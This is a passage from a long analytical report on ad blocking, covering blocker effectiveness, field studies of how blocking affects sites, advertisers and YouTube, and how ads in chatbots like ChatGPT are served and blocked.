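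uBlock Origin depended on the older interface, and *SoK* records its removal from the Chrome Web Store in 2025. The store had listed more than 34 million users for the extension in August 2024. At least 14 million remained in June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome’s ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility—and a tougher audience* (2026). EMARKETER expected Chrome to end its last support for such extensions by July and millions of people to start seeing display ads again. Whether they do depends on what they install next. uBlock Origin Lite, the replacement, removed as many ads as the original in the Chrome experiment. Firefox kept the older interface, and the browser Brave applies the filter lists without any extension, as *Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

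### Ads that the rules don't reach

Some blockers have failed because of bugs in how they handle frames, the small pages within a page where websites often load ads. A "local" frame has no address of its own, and the site fills it in with a script. Several blockers couldn't work out which site such a frame belonged to, so they applied the wrong rules or none. *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14.3% of the 21,965 sites visited had local frames making requests that popular filter lists would block.

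That figure is close to a worst case. It includes trackers as well as ads, and the flaws varied by product. Brave's iPhone browser ignored the lists completely inside these frames, while uBlock Origin Lite and the Adblock Plus iPhone app failed only at hiding elements. Ukani and colleagues couldn't tell whether any site did this deliberately. Brave, Apple's Safari, AdGuard and DuckDuckGo have since fixed their software.

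Browser extensions can't block ads in mobile apps, which is a bigger gap. *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026) found that DNS blocking substantially cut the number of requests carrying data out of all three puzzle games it covered. AdGuard reported blocking 17,900 ads across the test runs.

A blocker's count of blocked requests can be much higher than the number of ads a person would have seen. Without a blocker, the games contacted the advertising company AppLovin about 42 times per run. With AdGuard running, the blocker counted 264 blocked AppLovin requests per run, probably because a game that fails to load an ad keeps trying. Players may want some of the ads, such as those they watch in exchange for a reward in the game. AdGuard allows exceptions for these, but someone who uses a public ad-blocking DNS server generally has to accept the provider's choices.

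Snyder and colleagues saw advertisers switch to first-party delivery 84 times in their crawl. On CNN's site, for example, a file that EasyList had blocked at ssl.cdn.turner.com reappeared at cdn.cnn.com, where the rule no longer applied. A site can also disguise another company's server by creating a subdomain of its own, such as metrics.recipes.example, and making it a DNS alias for that server. The address the browser requests then contains only the site's own name. uBlock Origin has looked up the real name behind such aliases since 2019, but only on Firefox.

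Element hiding can still remove many first-party ads, but it fails when a service builds the ads into a video. Streaming services cut a video into pieces a few seconds long and send the player a list of pieces to fetch. Normally the player requests an ad separately, and a blocker can stop that request. With server-side insertion, the service puts the commercial's pieces in the same list as the show's. A blocker can still drop the commercial's pieces if they have recognisable names. If every piece comes from the same address and has the same kind of name, no filter rule can separate the commercial from the show, and hiding the player would hide both.

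### Acceptable Ads

Other ads get through because the blocker allows them. In 2011, Adblock Plus introduced Acceptable Ads, which allows labelled ads that meet limits on size, format, placement and behaviour. For example, an ad may appear above, beside or below the main content but may not interrupt it. Larger advertisers pay to take part, and most of the money goes to eyeo.

eyeo says that 96% of the 400 million people whose blocker includes the programme have it switched on. The methodology page gives an opt-out rate of 6%, which would make the figure 94%, the same as in 2023, so that page may be out of date. The difference hardly matters. Since the programme is on unless the user turns it off, either number shows mainly that few people change the setting. It doesn't show that 96% of users chose to see these ads.

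The Chrome experiment gives a rough idea of how many ads the Acceptable Ads programme lets through. AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin Lite each removed as many ads as all four newer blockers running together, but Adblock Plus removed 0.28 fewer per home page. The group average was 1.42, so the other three must have removed about 1.49 each and Adblock Plus about 1.21, nearly a fifth fewer. All the blockers ran on their default settings, so Acceptable Ads is the most likely explanation, although the researchers didn't test it by switching the programme off.

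### Blocking by appearance

In 2017, *The Future of Ad Blocking*, by Storey and colleagues, proposed that blockers stop identifying ads by their addresses. It treated ad blocking as a contest with a limited number of moves, which Drazner and colleagues summarise in three stages. First, users block ads and advertisers disguise them; next, websites detect blockers and blockers hide themselves; finally, blockers attack the detection scripts and websites disguise those too. By 2017 the second stage was well under way. Estimates of how many sites tried to detect blockers ranged from 0.7% of the top 100,000 to 30.5% of the top 5,000, depending mostly on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

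Storey and colleagues thought advertising law offered a way out of the first stage, because it requires ads to be recognisable to people, usually by a label such as "Sponsored". A site can keep scrambling its addresses and class names, but scrambling the label would break the rules. Software that examines the finished page as a person would see it could therefore find the ad.

Percival, which Din and colleagues built in 2019, used a small neural network to check each image just before the browser drew it and left out those that looked like ads. Its classifications matched EasyList's about 97% of the time, and it slowed page rendering by less than 5%. It could also detect ads that Facebook served from its own domain.

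Tramèr and colleagues had already shown the weakness of this approach in *AdVersarial* (2018). They got ads past seven detectors by making small changes to the pixels, hard for a person to notice. They could also make a detector remove harmless content. In one attack, a doctored image in one person's Facebook post caused the blocker to hide somebody else's post. An advertiser can prepare such images in advance, because the detector runs on users' devices and anyone can download a copy to test them on. Filter rules are just as open, but a volunteer can correct a rule in minutes, while a fooled network has to be retrained.

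Ad blocker companies later tried several versions of the idea, according to Ad-Shield's *Do Adblockers Use AI To Block Ads?* (2026). In 2021 and 2022 eyeo trained a model on page structure and network behaviour, using filter lists to label the training data. It worked, but used too much processing power, memory and battery for everyday browsing. Brave mapped which scripts on a page had called which resources and judged each resource by its place in the map. Browser updates kept threatening to break this system, and maintaining it eventually took more work than it was worth.

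AdGuard has since tried three ways of using language models to detect ads. Comparing a numerical summary of the content with known ads was fast but imprecise. Asking a model whether something was an ad worked better but cost more. Giving a model a screenshot was the most accurate method but took 10 to 15 seconds, by which time most people have scrolled past the ad.

Ad-Shield concludes that models won't replace filter lists soon. It calculates that at half a cent per model request, blocking the 200 trillion ads that Adblock Plus claims to have blocked would have cost $1 trillion. The comparison is unfair because it assumes a model request for every blocked ad. The same banner doesn't need to be examined each time it appears, and as the Android games show, blocked requests can far outnumber ads. It would be cheaper to have a model examine a new ad once and write a rule, which then costs almost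 nothing to apply. Ad-Shield says this is already happening, that it cuts the time between a new ad placement and a working filter from days to hours, and that first-party ads will be affected most. Ad-Shield gains if publishers believe this, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

### From one user's ads to everyone's

None of these measurements gives an exact removal rate. Ad-Shield calls the results "near-flawless" for ordinary users. The Chrome experiment supports that only indirectly. Three blockers built by different teams removed the same number of ads, and adding more blockers removed no others. Any one of them can fairly be said to remove most display ads for someone browsing the web on a laptop, and 90% is a reasonable figure to use in calculations.

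The exact removal rate has a fairly small effect on the share of ads removed across all users. If 30% of users block ads and everyone browses equally, a blocker that removes 90% of the ads its users would see takes away 27% of all ads, as in the made-up example earlier. At 80% the share would be 24%, and with a perfect blocker it would be 30%. Better blocking technology cannot raise the total above the share of page views that come from people who block.

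The Acceptable Ads programme lowers the 27% figure slightly. About 35% of the people in eyeo's count of blocker users have the programme switched on. If their blockers remove a fifth fewer ads than other users' blockers do, the figure falls to about 25%.

Blocking removes a larger share of ads when people with blockers browse more than others. In the earlier example, where three people in ten have a blocker and each opens twice as many pages as the others, blocking would remove about 42% of ads. Blocking would remove most display ads only if people with blockers accounted for more than 56% of page views. If they open twice as many pages as others, that means 38% of users. Indonesia's 41% would be just enough if all of them were heavy users with the blocker always on, but that rate comes from a survey that includes occasional users.

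| Where the ads appear | Share with a blocker | Share of ads removed, at 90% per user |
|---|---|---|
| Web worldwide, regular users only | about 20% | 18% |
| Web worldwide, occasional users included | about 30% | 27% |
| Desktop, rich countries | 25–40% | 23–36% |
| Phones, United States | 15–22% | 14–20% |
| Gaming sites, by traffic (Ad-Shield) | 34% | 31% |
| Technology sites, by traffic (Ad-Shield) | 30% | 27% |

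The second row is too high because it counts occasional users in full. The last two rows leave out mild blockers, so they may be too low.

Which ads a blocker removes also depends on the site's language. EasyList covers most of what English-speaking users need, but others often need an additional regional list. Snyder and colleagues found that iPhones limited a blocker to 50,000 rules and that EasyList's network rules alone took up 40,000, which left little room for a second list.

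The largest differences come from apps. A service might show half its ads on its website and half in a phone app where blockers remove none, because nobody has a DNS filter or the ads come from the service's own domain. If 30% of website visitors use a blocker that removes 90% of the ads there, blockers would remove 13.5% of the service's ads overall.

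## Field studies of what blocking does to ad-funded sites

The share of ads that blockers remove shows how much advertising an operator loses if everyone behaves as before. But people who stop seeing ads may visit a site more often, and a site that earns less may get worse and lose visitors. A few researchers have followed real users or sites to see whether this happens. YouTube has spent more than three years trying to stop people from using blockers on its service.

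### What people do after installing a blocker

In *The Effect of Ad Blocking on User Engagement with the Web*, Miroglio, Zeber and colleagues (2018) used activity data that Firefox sends to its maker, Mozilla, where they all worked. They studied Americans who installed the browser in February 2017 and added no extensions for four weeks. They then compared people who installed an extension in the next two weeks with people who never did, measuring both groups' browsing over the following four weeks.

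People who install extensions tend to be keener users already, so the researchers used the first four weeks of data, such as hours, pages and searches, to estimate how likely each person was to install one. They then paired each installer with a non-installer who had almost the same estimate, and adjusted for earlier browsing.

People who installed Adblock Plus or uBlock Origin spent 28% more active time in the browser than their counterparts and loaded 15% more pages, but did no more searches. Some of the increase probably has nothing to do with ads, because people who installed any extension spent 11% more time and loaded 10% more pages. If that is the right baseline, blocking itself added about 15% to active time and 5% to pages.

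The main weakness is that Firefox records only browsing done in Firefox. Someone switching from Chrome would install a blocker and browse more in Firefox without spending more time on the web overall. Four weeks is also short enough that the novelty of seeing fewer ads could affect the results.

*How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?* (Yan, Miller and Skiera, 2022) analysed 3.1 million visits to a European newspaper's website over 16 weeks in 2015. The visits came from 79,856 registered readers, whom the publisher could follow from week to week. All the articles were free, and the site did not turn away people who blocked ads. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each adopter's reading with the change among similar readers who had no blocker. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between people and of events that affect everybody,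 such as a big news week.

Readers who started using an ad blocker read 43% more articles in the week they adopted it and the week after, and 21% more in later weeks. For a typical reader, this meant one or two extra articles a week. Most of the increase came from extra visits, and it was larger among people who had previously read little. Readers who gave up a blocker read about 26% less at first, but that result was not statistically significant.

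The publisher recorded blocked page views, not installations, so Yan and colleagues counted a reader as an adopter when blocked pages appeared after two weeks without any. A reader who had long used a blocker on a second laptop would count as a new adopter on first opening the newspaper there, which is more likely to happen in a week of heavy reading. This may explain part of the jump in the first two weeks. Adopters also read slightly more on iPhones whose browser could not yet block ads. Yan and colleagues think the new habit carried over to the phone, but some adopters may simply have been reading more news at the time.

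### What happens to sites over three years

In *The Effect of Ad Blocking on Website Traffic and Quality* (2018), Benjamin Shiller, Joel Waldfogel and Johnny Ryan compared the share of each website's visitors who blocked ads with the later change in its traffic. Each additional percentage point of blocking was associated with 0.67% less traffic over 35 months. The affected sites also published less over time, which is consistent with lost revenue leading to less content and then to fewer visitors.

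Ad blocking reduces both a site's traffic and the share of its visitors who see ads. If each percentage point of blocking reduces traffic by the same amount, a site where 20% of visitors block ads ends up with about 13% less traffic after three years than an identical site where nobody does. A fifth of its remaining visitors see no ads, so it shows about 31% fewer ads, when a simple count of blockers would suggest 20%.

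This estimate depends on separating the effect of blocking from other changes that affected the same sites. Blocking is most common on gaming and technology sites, which may have lost visitors to video and phone apps regardless of blocking. The researchers also inferred a site's quality largely from its traffic. Ryan worked at the time for PageFair, which had a stake in the result.

Blocker users can read more even as sites with many blocker users shrink. The reader gets a cleaner page at once, while the loss of revenue builds up over years and affects every visitor, including people who never blocked anything. Yan and colleagues doubt that their short observation period explains the difference between these findings, and point out that the monthly audience of the newspaper they studied grew by 173% between 2015 and 2020. But the newspaper also launched new products and sought readers in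 other countries during those years, and one growing newspaper is weak evidence about thousands of other sites.

### What advertisers lose

Advertisers lose nothing from ad blocking if the people who block ads would have ignored them anyway. Todri (2021), in *The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, tested this with data on 92,529 American internet users who had bought something online between 2015 and 2018. With their consent, software on their computers recorded the sites they visited, their purchases and any ad blocker they installed. About 10% installed one during the four years. Todri compared each person's weekly spending before and after installation with that of people who had not installed one.

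Installing a blocker reduced online spending by 1.45%. Spending on brands the person had never bought before fell by about 5%, while spending on familiar brands rose by about 3%. The fall came almost entirely from brands that advertised heavily online. People with blockers also visited search engines 5.6% less often and shopping sites 5.5% less often, so they did not make up for the missing ads by looking for products themselves. Miroglio and colleagues saw no change in searches, but they counted only searches from Firefox's own search boxes.

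For the invented flour brand Bellgrain, this would mean that a blocker matters most when the cook has never bought its flour.

Todri checked the result by comparing people in postcodes where blockers spread faster or slower, assuming that neighbours tell each other about blockers but don't otherwise affect each other's shopping. The panel had only about six people per postcode, and neighbours may be alike in other ways that affect what they buy. The 1.45% is also inexact because it depends partly on how Todri handled zeros. Most people buy nothing online in most weeks, so Todri added one dollar to each amount before taking logarithms. Adding ten dollars instead could give a different percentage.

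The headline total, a loss of $14.2 billion a year, is much less reliable because it extends an estimate from American computers to 615 million blocker users worldwide, many of whom use phones and spend less.

*The drivers and consequences of ad blocking* (de Haan, 2024) compares people who use ad blockers with people who don't, when both see the same banners. It was an experiment followed by a survey, not a study of people browsing as usual. According to the American Marketing Association's *Ad Blockers Are an Opportunity, Not a Threat*, the blocker users spent 10% to 20% less time on the page, rated the site lower and paid less attention to the banners. The ads were 190% more effective for people who didn't use blockers.

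eyeo's 2026 report presents the 10% to 20% as the result of forcing ads on people who block them. The comparison can't show that. The blocker users may spend less time on such pages with or without ads, and the way to find out would be to show some of them the same page without any.

The 190% figure means that an ad shown to a blocker user is worth only about a third as much as an ad shown to somebody else. In the earlier example, 30% of people have a blocker that removes 90% of their ads, so blocking removes 27% of all ads. If the missing ads would have worked a third as well as the others, advertisers lose only about 12% of the total effect. An operator's revenue loss would be that small only if advertisers paid by results or paid more for the remaining audience.

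de Haan and Todri do not contradict each other. Ads can work less well on people who block them and still change what some of them buy.

### What happens when a site insists on ads

Many sites show ad-block users a wall, a message telling them to switch off their blocker or leave. Zhao, Kalra and colleagues (2020), in *To be Tough or Soft*, tested one on the Forbes website, where one of the researchers worked. They randomly assigned 40,000 blocker users to two groups. From 13 September 2018, one group saw the wall, while the other kept seeing the milder ads that blocker companies let through. This is the only large randomised experiment among the field studies here, so it doesn't depend on finding similar people to compare.

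Over the next 40 days or so, the wall reduced page views per session by 19%, time on the site by 23%, and actions such as scrolling and playing videos by 37%. It also increased the time before a person's next visit by about a fifth.

Zhao and colleagues divided users into three groups by how much they had used the site before the wall went up. They concluded that the wall drove off casual visitors and had no significant effect on the most loyal ones. The ranges in the last column, calculated from their standard errors, show how uncertain these estimates are.

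| Earlier use of the site | Share of users | Share of visits | Change in page views | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86% | 56% | −23% | −26% to −19% |
| Medium | 13% | 33% | −11% | −23% to +4% |
| High | 1.4% | 11% | −2% | −30% to +38% |

The result for casual visitors is solid. But the loyal group had only about 540 people, split between the wall and the milder ads, so the experiment could have missed a drop of almost a third.

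People who stayed became more willing to switch off their blocker, but the share of sessions in which visitors allowed ads rose from 48% in the first 20 days to 66% in the next 20 mostly because people who refused had stopped coming. Visits per person fell from 1.96 to 1.33 over the same period. If both averages cover the same people, sessions with full ads fell from about 0.95 per person to 0.87. Zhao and colleagues advise against a wall unless a site has many loyal readers, and suggest letting new visitors in for a while before showing it. They measured use of the site rather than revenue, so it's unclear whether the people who allowed ads were worth more to the site than the people who left.

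### YouTube's campaign since 2023

YouTube is harder to replace than many sites because many of its videos aren't available anywhere else. In May 2023, some viewers began seeing a message that YouTube did not allow ad blockers. According to Tubefilter's *Adblockpocalypse* (2023), the message blocked the video until the viewer allowed ads on YouTube or subscribed to YouTube Premium, its ad-free paid plan. 9to5Google reported that by early November the campaign was affecting virtually everyone with a blocker.

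Wired asked ad-blocker companies about their user numbers, and other outlets repeated the figures. About 6,000 people a day usually uninstalled AdGuard's Chrome extension. That rose to more than 11,000 a day from 9 October, according to Madhyamam's *Record number of uninstalls as YouTube cracks down on ad-blockers*, and went as high as 52,000 that month, according to Chipp.in. Ghostery had three to five times its normal number of uninstalls, and more than 90% of the people who answered its exit survey said the extension no longer worked on YouTube.

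New installs rose as well. AdGuard's reached about 60,000, which offset its uninstalls. Ghostery's total users were flat for October, and another blocker, AdLock, had 30% more installs and 30% more uninstalls. According to Android Authority, Ghostery had 30% more installs on Microsoft's Edge browser as people looked for a combination of browser and blocker that still worked. AdGuard later said that after about a month of turbulence, its daily installs stayed above its daily uninstalls.

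The "record uninstalls" in the headlines therefore came mostly from people switching between blockers. They were also few compared with AdGuard's 75 million users across all its products. At 11,000 uninstalls a day instead of 6,000, AdGuard would have had about 115,000 extra between 9 October and the end of the month.

EMARKETER cites a survey of 1,000 American YouTube users by the website All About Cookies. Only 11% said YouTube's crackdown on ad blockers made them less likely to use one, while 22% said it made them more likely to look for one. Most were unwilling to pay for YouTube Premium. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and those annoyed by a warning message may resist less than they predicted.

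YouTube has since made blocking harder in other ways. In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock, an extension that skips sponsors' messages inside videos, reported that YouTube was testing server-side insertion, which puts ads into the video stream so that a blocker has no separate ad request to stop. The player still needs the ad's start time to show a link and prevent skipping, and a blocker can look for that information. According to EMARKETER, by June 2025 YouTube had closed more loopholes and was deliberately slowing videos for people with active blockers.

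In August 2025 many YouTube video makers noticed a sharp drop in their desktop view counts, while their likes and advertising income held up. Some suspected that a filter list had started to block the request that records a view. YouTube said in September that it had no general fault, and that ad blockers and similar tools could make reported view counts inaccurate. If the suspicion was right, the uncounted viewers had never seen the ads, which would explain why income did not fall with the views. Video makers may still have lost income from sponsors who pay them directly, because those sponsors often look at view counts.

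EMARKETER's review for 2026 says ad blockers are still adapting to YouTube's detection methods. After three years, YouTube has not got rid of them, but it has made them less convenient because viewers have to keep finding one that works.

The public figures on YouTube's campaign come from blocker companies, which count installs and uninstalls, and this seriously limits the campaign's value as a natural experiment. The figures don't show how many viewers allowed ads on YouTube but kept their blocker for other sites, which was one of the options YouTube offered, or how many subscribed or watched less. They also don't compare viewers who got the warnings early with those who got them later, which YouTube could have done because it introduced the warnings gradually. They do show that few people gave up blocking altogether because one platform, even a very strong one, refused to serve them.

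### Which findings carry over to a chatbot

The finding that people use a service more when it has no ads probably carries over to chatbots, since nothing about it is specific to news. The newspaper's registered readers are the closest match to a chatbot's logged-in users. An extra article view costs a newspaper almost nothing, but a chatbot has to run its model again for every answer. If 20% of a chatbot's users blocked ads and therefore asked 21% more questions, the operator would have to pay for about 4% more answers and would earn no ad revenue from them. Daily limits on free use would reduce this extra cost.

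The cost of each answer also gives a chatbot operator more reason than a news site to refuse people who block ads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an answer costs one cent and the ads next to it bring in 1.5 cents. The operator loses a dollar by giving one answer each to 100 people who block all ads. If a wall drives away 60 of them and the other 40 accept ads, the operator makes 20 cents. A news site would save almost nothing when those 60 people left, and Forbes was already earning something from visitors with ad blockers through the milder ads.

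A chatbot operator can also enforce a refusal more easily. Forbes recognised its visitors by cookies, which anyone can delete, whereas a chatbot with accounts can apply a lower limit to the same person on every device. Requiring a login probably wouldn't keep blocker users away. In a Harris Poll survey for eyeo in April 2026, 73% of Americans who used a blocker said they would be at least somewhat likely to create an account or log in to read articles, compared with 62% of others.

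It is less clear whether the refused users would stay. YouTube's viewers had a strong reason to look for a way around the warnings, because they couldn't get the same videos elsewhere. Someone who wants a pizza recipe can get one from several free chatbots, so casual users may behave more like the Forbes visitors in the lowest group and leave. People who have stored months of conversations and preferences in one chatbot have more reason to stay, but we can't tell from the Forbes or YouTube cases how large that group is.

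Refusing blocker users could also drive away future subscribers. Yan and colleagues found that a year and a half after the European newspaper introduced a paywall, the subscription rate was 30% higher among readers who used blockers than among other readers. The study compared totals, so it doesn't show that blocking led people to subscribe, and the newspaper showed ads to subscribers too. de Haan also found blocker users more likely to pay for ad-free content. The YouTube users who didn't want to pay for Premium are evidence against this, but they were asked about a service they had been getting for free.

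The long decline that Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan measured at websites may not take the same form at chatbot companies. A small website that loses advertising has little other money to pay its writers, but a chatbot company can also draw on subscriptions, business customers and investors, and often serves paying users with the same model. A shortfall in advertising would more likely lead to a weaker model or tighter limits on the free plan than to a worse product for everyone.

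Todri's result probably carries over to chatbots, at least in direction, because it concerns how ads affect buyers rather than what kind of site shows them. A person asking a chatbot which flour to buy is closer to a purchase than a person reading the news, so a blocked ad there may cost the advertiser more than 1.45%. But none of these studies measured ads in chatbots.

*The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure* (Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2024, preliminary draft) reports an experiment in which more non-users took up ad blocking after trying it than past users gave it up after seeing ads again. If this holds for chatbots, an operator that starts with intrusive ads and later tones them down may not win back the people who installed a blocker in the meantime.

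## Ads in working chatbots and how many are blocked

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot that carries ads, and most of the evidence about chatbot advertising concerns it. According to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI doesn't show ads on the more expensive plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

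The ads spread quickly after the American test began in February. OpenAI announced plans for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May, according to *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), the Filipino edition of its launch announcement. At the end of August it opened direct ad buying in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

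### What ChatGPT's ads look like

The ordinary ChatGPT ad is a labelled sponsored box below the answer, with a short description, an image and a link. Users see one at a time, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. At launch only logged-in adults could get ads, but the help page now also covers logged-out users, whose ads must suit all ages.

Many answers have no ads. OpenAI does not show ads in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update the chatbot's memory of the user.

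At first, each ad showed one product from one advertiser. OpenAI then added a carousel that shows several products side by side, taken directly from retailers' product feeds. Digiday compares it to Google's Shopping results. OpenAI's system selects which format each user sees, and advertisers cannot choose.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. Clicking one of these ads starts a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. A blocker that hides the ad also keeps the user from starting the conversation. A user who does start one has chosen to talk to a sales agent, so a filter would have little reason to block the conversation.

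The newest ad format appears while a user waits for ChatGPT to process a prompt. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported on 5 October that OpenAI would test these ads, starting with image generation. By 10 November, Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, could reproduce one. It appeared under the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappeared when the image was ready. The ad can include several pictures from the same advertiser. One early viewer, Juozas Kaziukėnas, complained that his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food".

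An ad in this position is harder to ignore than a box below an answer, since the user has nothing else to look at. A blocker could hide it the same way, but the user would still have to wait for the picture.

### How OpenAI picks an ad

OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes the replies. According to EconoTimes, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model also reads the chat and suggests possible ads.

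The candidates then compete in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes it as a relevance-weighted second-price auction in which advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. In a common form of this auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay in first place. Suppose Bellgrain, the invented flour brand, bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a kitchen shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The products are 2.4 and 2.0, so Bellgrain wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click.

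Because the two systems are separate, a slow or failed ad service doesn't hold up the answer. The separation also makes the ads easy to block, since the answer still arrives as usual when a blocker stops the ad. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to make the answer wait for the ad, and then every fault in the ad system would also disrupt the chatbot.

OpenAI has made deals with Magnite and PubMatic to help sell ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the two companies' software to place ads on websites. For ChatGPT, they use it to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, while OpenAI's own system stays in control. The user's browser therefore probably never contacts Magnite or PubMatic, in which case blocking their addresses would achieve nothing.

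OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" them. By default the chatbot cannot see the ad below its answer, so a user who wants to ask about the ad has to share it through a menu. This separation makes it easier to believe that no advertiser's text gets into an answer. It would not stop OpenAI from favouring advertisers in other ways, such as when it trains the model, so on that point users have only the company's word.

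### Avoiding ads without a blocker

People on the Free plan can turn off ads in ChatGPT's settings, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Without image generation, they also never see the new ads shown while users wait for an image. When they reach the lower message limit, ChatGPT may offer them a paid plan or a button that turns the ads back on. A reviewer who tried the option for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* was not sure it was worth it.

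The option doesn't exist on Go, the cheap paid plan. A Go subscriber who wants no ads has to move up to Plus or Pro, or go back to Free and accept the lower limits. Go subscribers therefore have at least as much reason to install an ad blocker as Free users.

A blocker is better for users than OpenAI's own ad-free option, because they keep the full Free limits. But OpenAI could apply the same lower limits to any account whose browser hides the ads. That would be milder than the wall in the Forbes experiment, because users could keep chatting.

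### What other companies show

Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of the main AI services as of May 2026.

| Service | Paid ads with its answers | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Above, below and, in some countries, inside the summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer |
| Perplexity | No | Shows product cards, but advertisers can't pay to be in them |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Meta may use the conversations to choose ads on its other services |
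| Claude | No | Anthropic promises to keep it free of ads |

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, its more conversational search. The ads in AI Overviews come from campaigns that businesses already run on Google, and anyone who searches can see them, whatever plan they have. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports that apparel and electronics had the most ads in a count across five shopping categories. Gemini, Google's separate chatbot app, had no documented ads in May.

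Copilot's ads come with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", text explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. An ad blocker can remove the ad and this text with one hiding rule if the text is inside the ad's box. If the text were part of the answer, that rule would leave it behind.

Perplexity's product cards have features of both ads and shopping tools. They let American users buy a product without leaving the site, and an algorithm ranks them without payment from advertisers. AdGuard wrote rules to hide the cards, which some ad blocker users will want. Hiding an unpaid card costs Perplexity no advertising revenue, but it may reduce sales.

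Meta's approach is the hardest to block because there may be no ad in the chat to hide. If somebody asks Meta AI about pizza ovens and later sees an oven ad on Facebook, the chat has helped Meta earn ad revenue. A blocker would have to hide the ad on Facebook or prevent Meta from using the conversation.

Anthropic makes the strongest promise, which covers in-text ads and steered answers as well as display ads. It says Claude's users will see no sponsored links next to their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and the answers will not include product placements for other companies that users did not request.

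### What outside observers found

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who gets ads on the free and low-cost plans. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a conference paper by the same three and Ro Encarnación, found that ChatGPT places its ads below the response, separate from the generated text. This conference paper was the only audit of ads in working chatbots that Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) knew of in November 2026. Their *Ads for Agents* measures a different kind of AI advertising.

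The audit supports OpenAI's account of where the ads go. Placement matters most for blocking because a browser extension can hide an ad that is separate from the answer. But it can't show on its own whether money affects what an answer recommends. Ads during image generation were introduced too late for the paper to cover.

How often ChatGPT shows ads depends heavily on the subject. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) covers Americans using ChatGPT on desktop computers, and reports that ads were also becoming more common in their retail conversations. If the pattern holds, it is awkward for OpenAI, because ad blocking is especially common on gaming sites. People who ask a chatbot about games are probably similar to those sites' visitors, so ChatGPT may be showing many ads to the users most likely to block them.

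OpenAI reported in March, without giving numbers, that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Dismissals would also be low if most people ignored the ads, and users who dislike ads enough to install a blocker never see one to dismiss.

### How many ChatGPT ads blockers remove

On ChatGPT's website, an element-hiding rule can hide the sponsored unit. A hypothetical rule such as `chatgpt.com##.sponsored-unit` would stop working if OpenAI changed the class name. Filter-list volunteers could then write a rule that looks for the label "Sponsored", which OpenAI has promised to keep. That rule would have to check that the word appears in a small, separate label, or it would also hide an answer about sponsored sports teams. If ChatGPT translates the label, the rule needs a version for each language.

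The only public count of blocked chatbot ads comes from eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus and AdBlock. Cornelius (2026), in *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million*, reported on 9 July that the two products had blocked 16 million ads on ChatGPT since late April. eyeo publishes its counts on a dashboard called the AI block-o-meter.

The software counts an ad when a rule from a public filter list blocks it and eyeo can attribute it to a known AI site. It doesn't record the conversation, the prompt or the full address of the page. eyeo combines the counts from all users and adds a little random noise, so nobody can trace a figure back to one person. The noise should make little difference to a total in the millions.

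Sixteen million blocked ads over ten or eleven weeks is a little more than 200,000 a day. If each person with one of these blockers would otherwise have seen two ads a day, that is about 100,000 people, which is tiny next to ChatGPT's audience. But the number of people who could have seen ads was also much smaller than that audience, since in late April the ads ran in only a few countries and on two plans.

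The figure leaves out a lot of blocking. It covers only two products, not AdGuard, uBlock Origin, Brave or Ghostery, even though some of them use the same public lists. The rules had worked since ads began in February, but nobody counted until late April, and in July the company was still building a counter for Copilot. The figure also predates the autumn expansion and the image-generation ads, so a count today would probably be much higher.

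The 16 million figure could also be too high. If ChatGPT's page keeps trying to load a missing ad, as the Android games probably did, the figure includes repeated attempts at one ad. A rule that hides the finished box wouldn't have this problem, but Cornelius doesn't explain how much of the total comes from each kind of rule.

The main limit of the 16 million count is that nobody has published how many ads ChatGPT showed or tried to show in the same period. These two products would have removed about 2% of them if the total was ten million a day, and about 20% if it was one million a day, but both totals are hypothetical.

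The count shows that blocking chatbot ads works on the web and happens at some scale, but we can't calculate the blocking rate among ChatGPT's users from it. eyeo has a commercial interest in people believing that its blockers work on chatbots, but a large total would serve that purpose even without a denominator, so there is no particular reason to doubt the number itself.

### Why the apps are out of reach

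Browser extensions can't block ads in ChatGPT's phone and desktop apps because the apps run outside the browser. Ghostery's *How to Block Ads on ChatGPT* therefore advises people who want to use its blocker to open ChatGPT in a browser.

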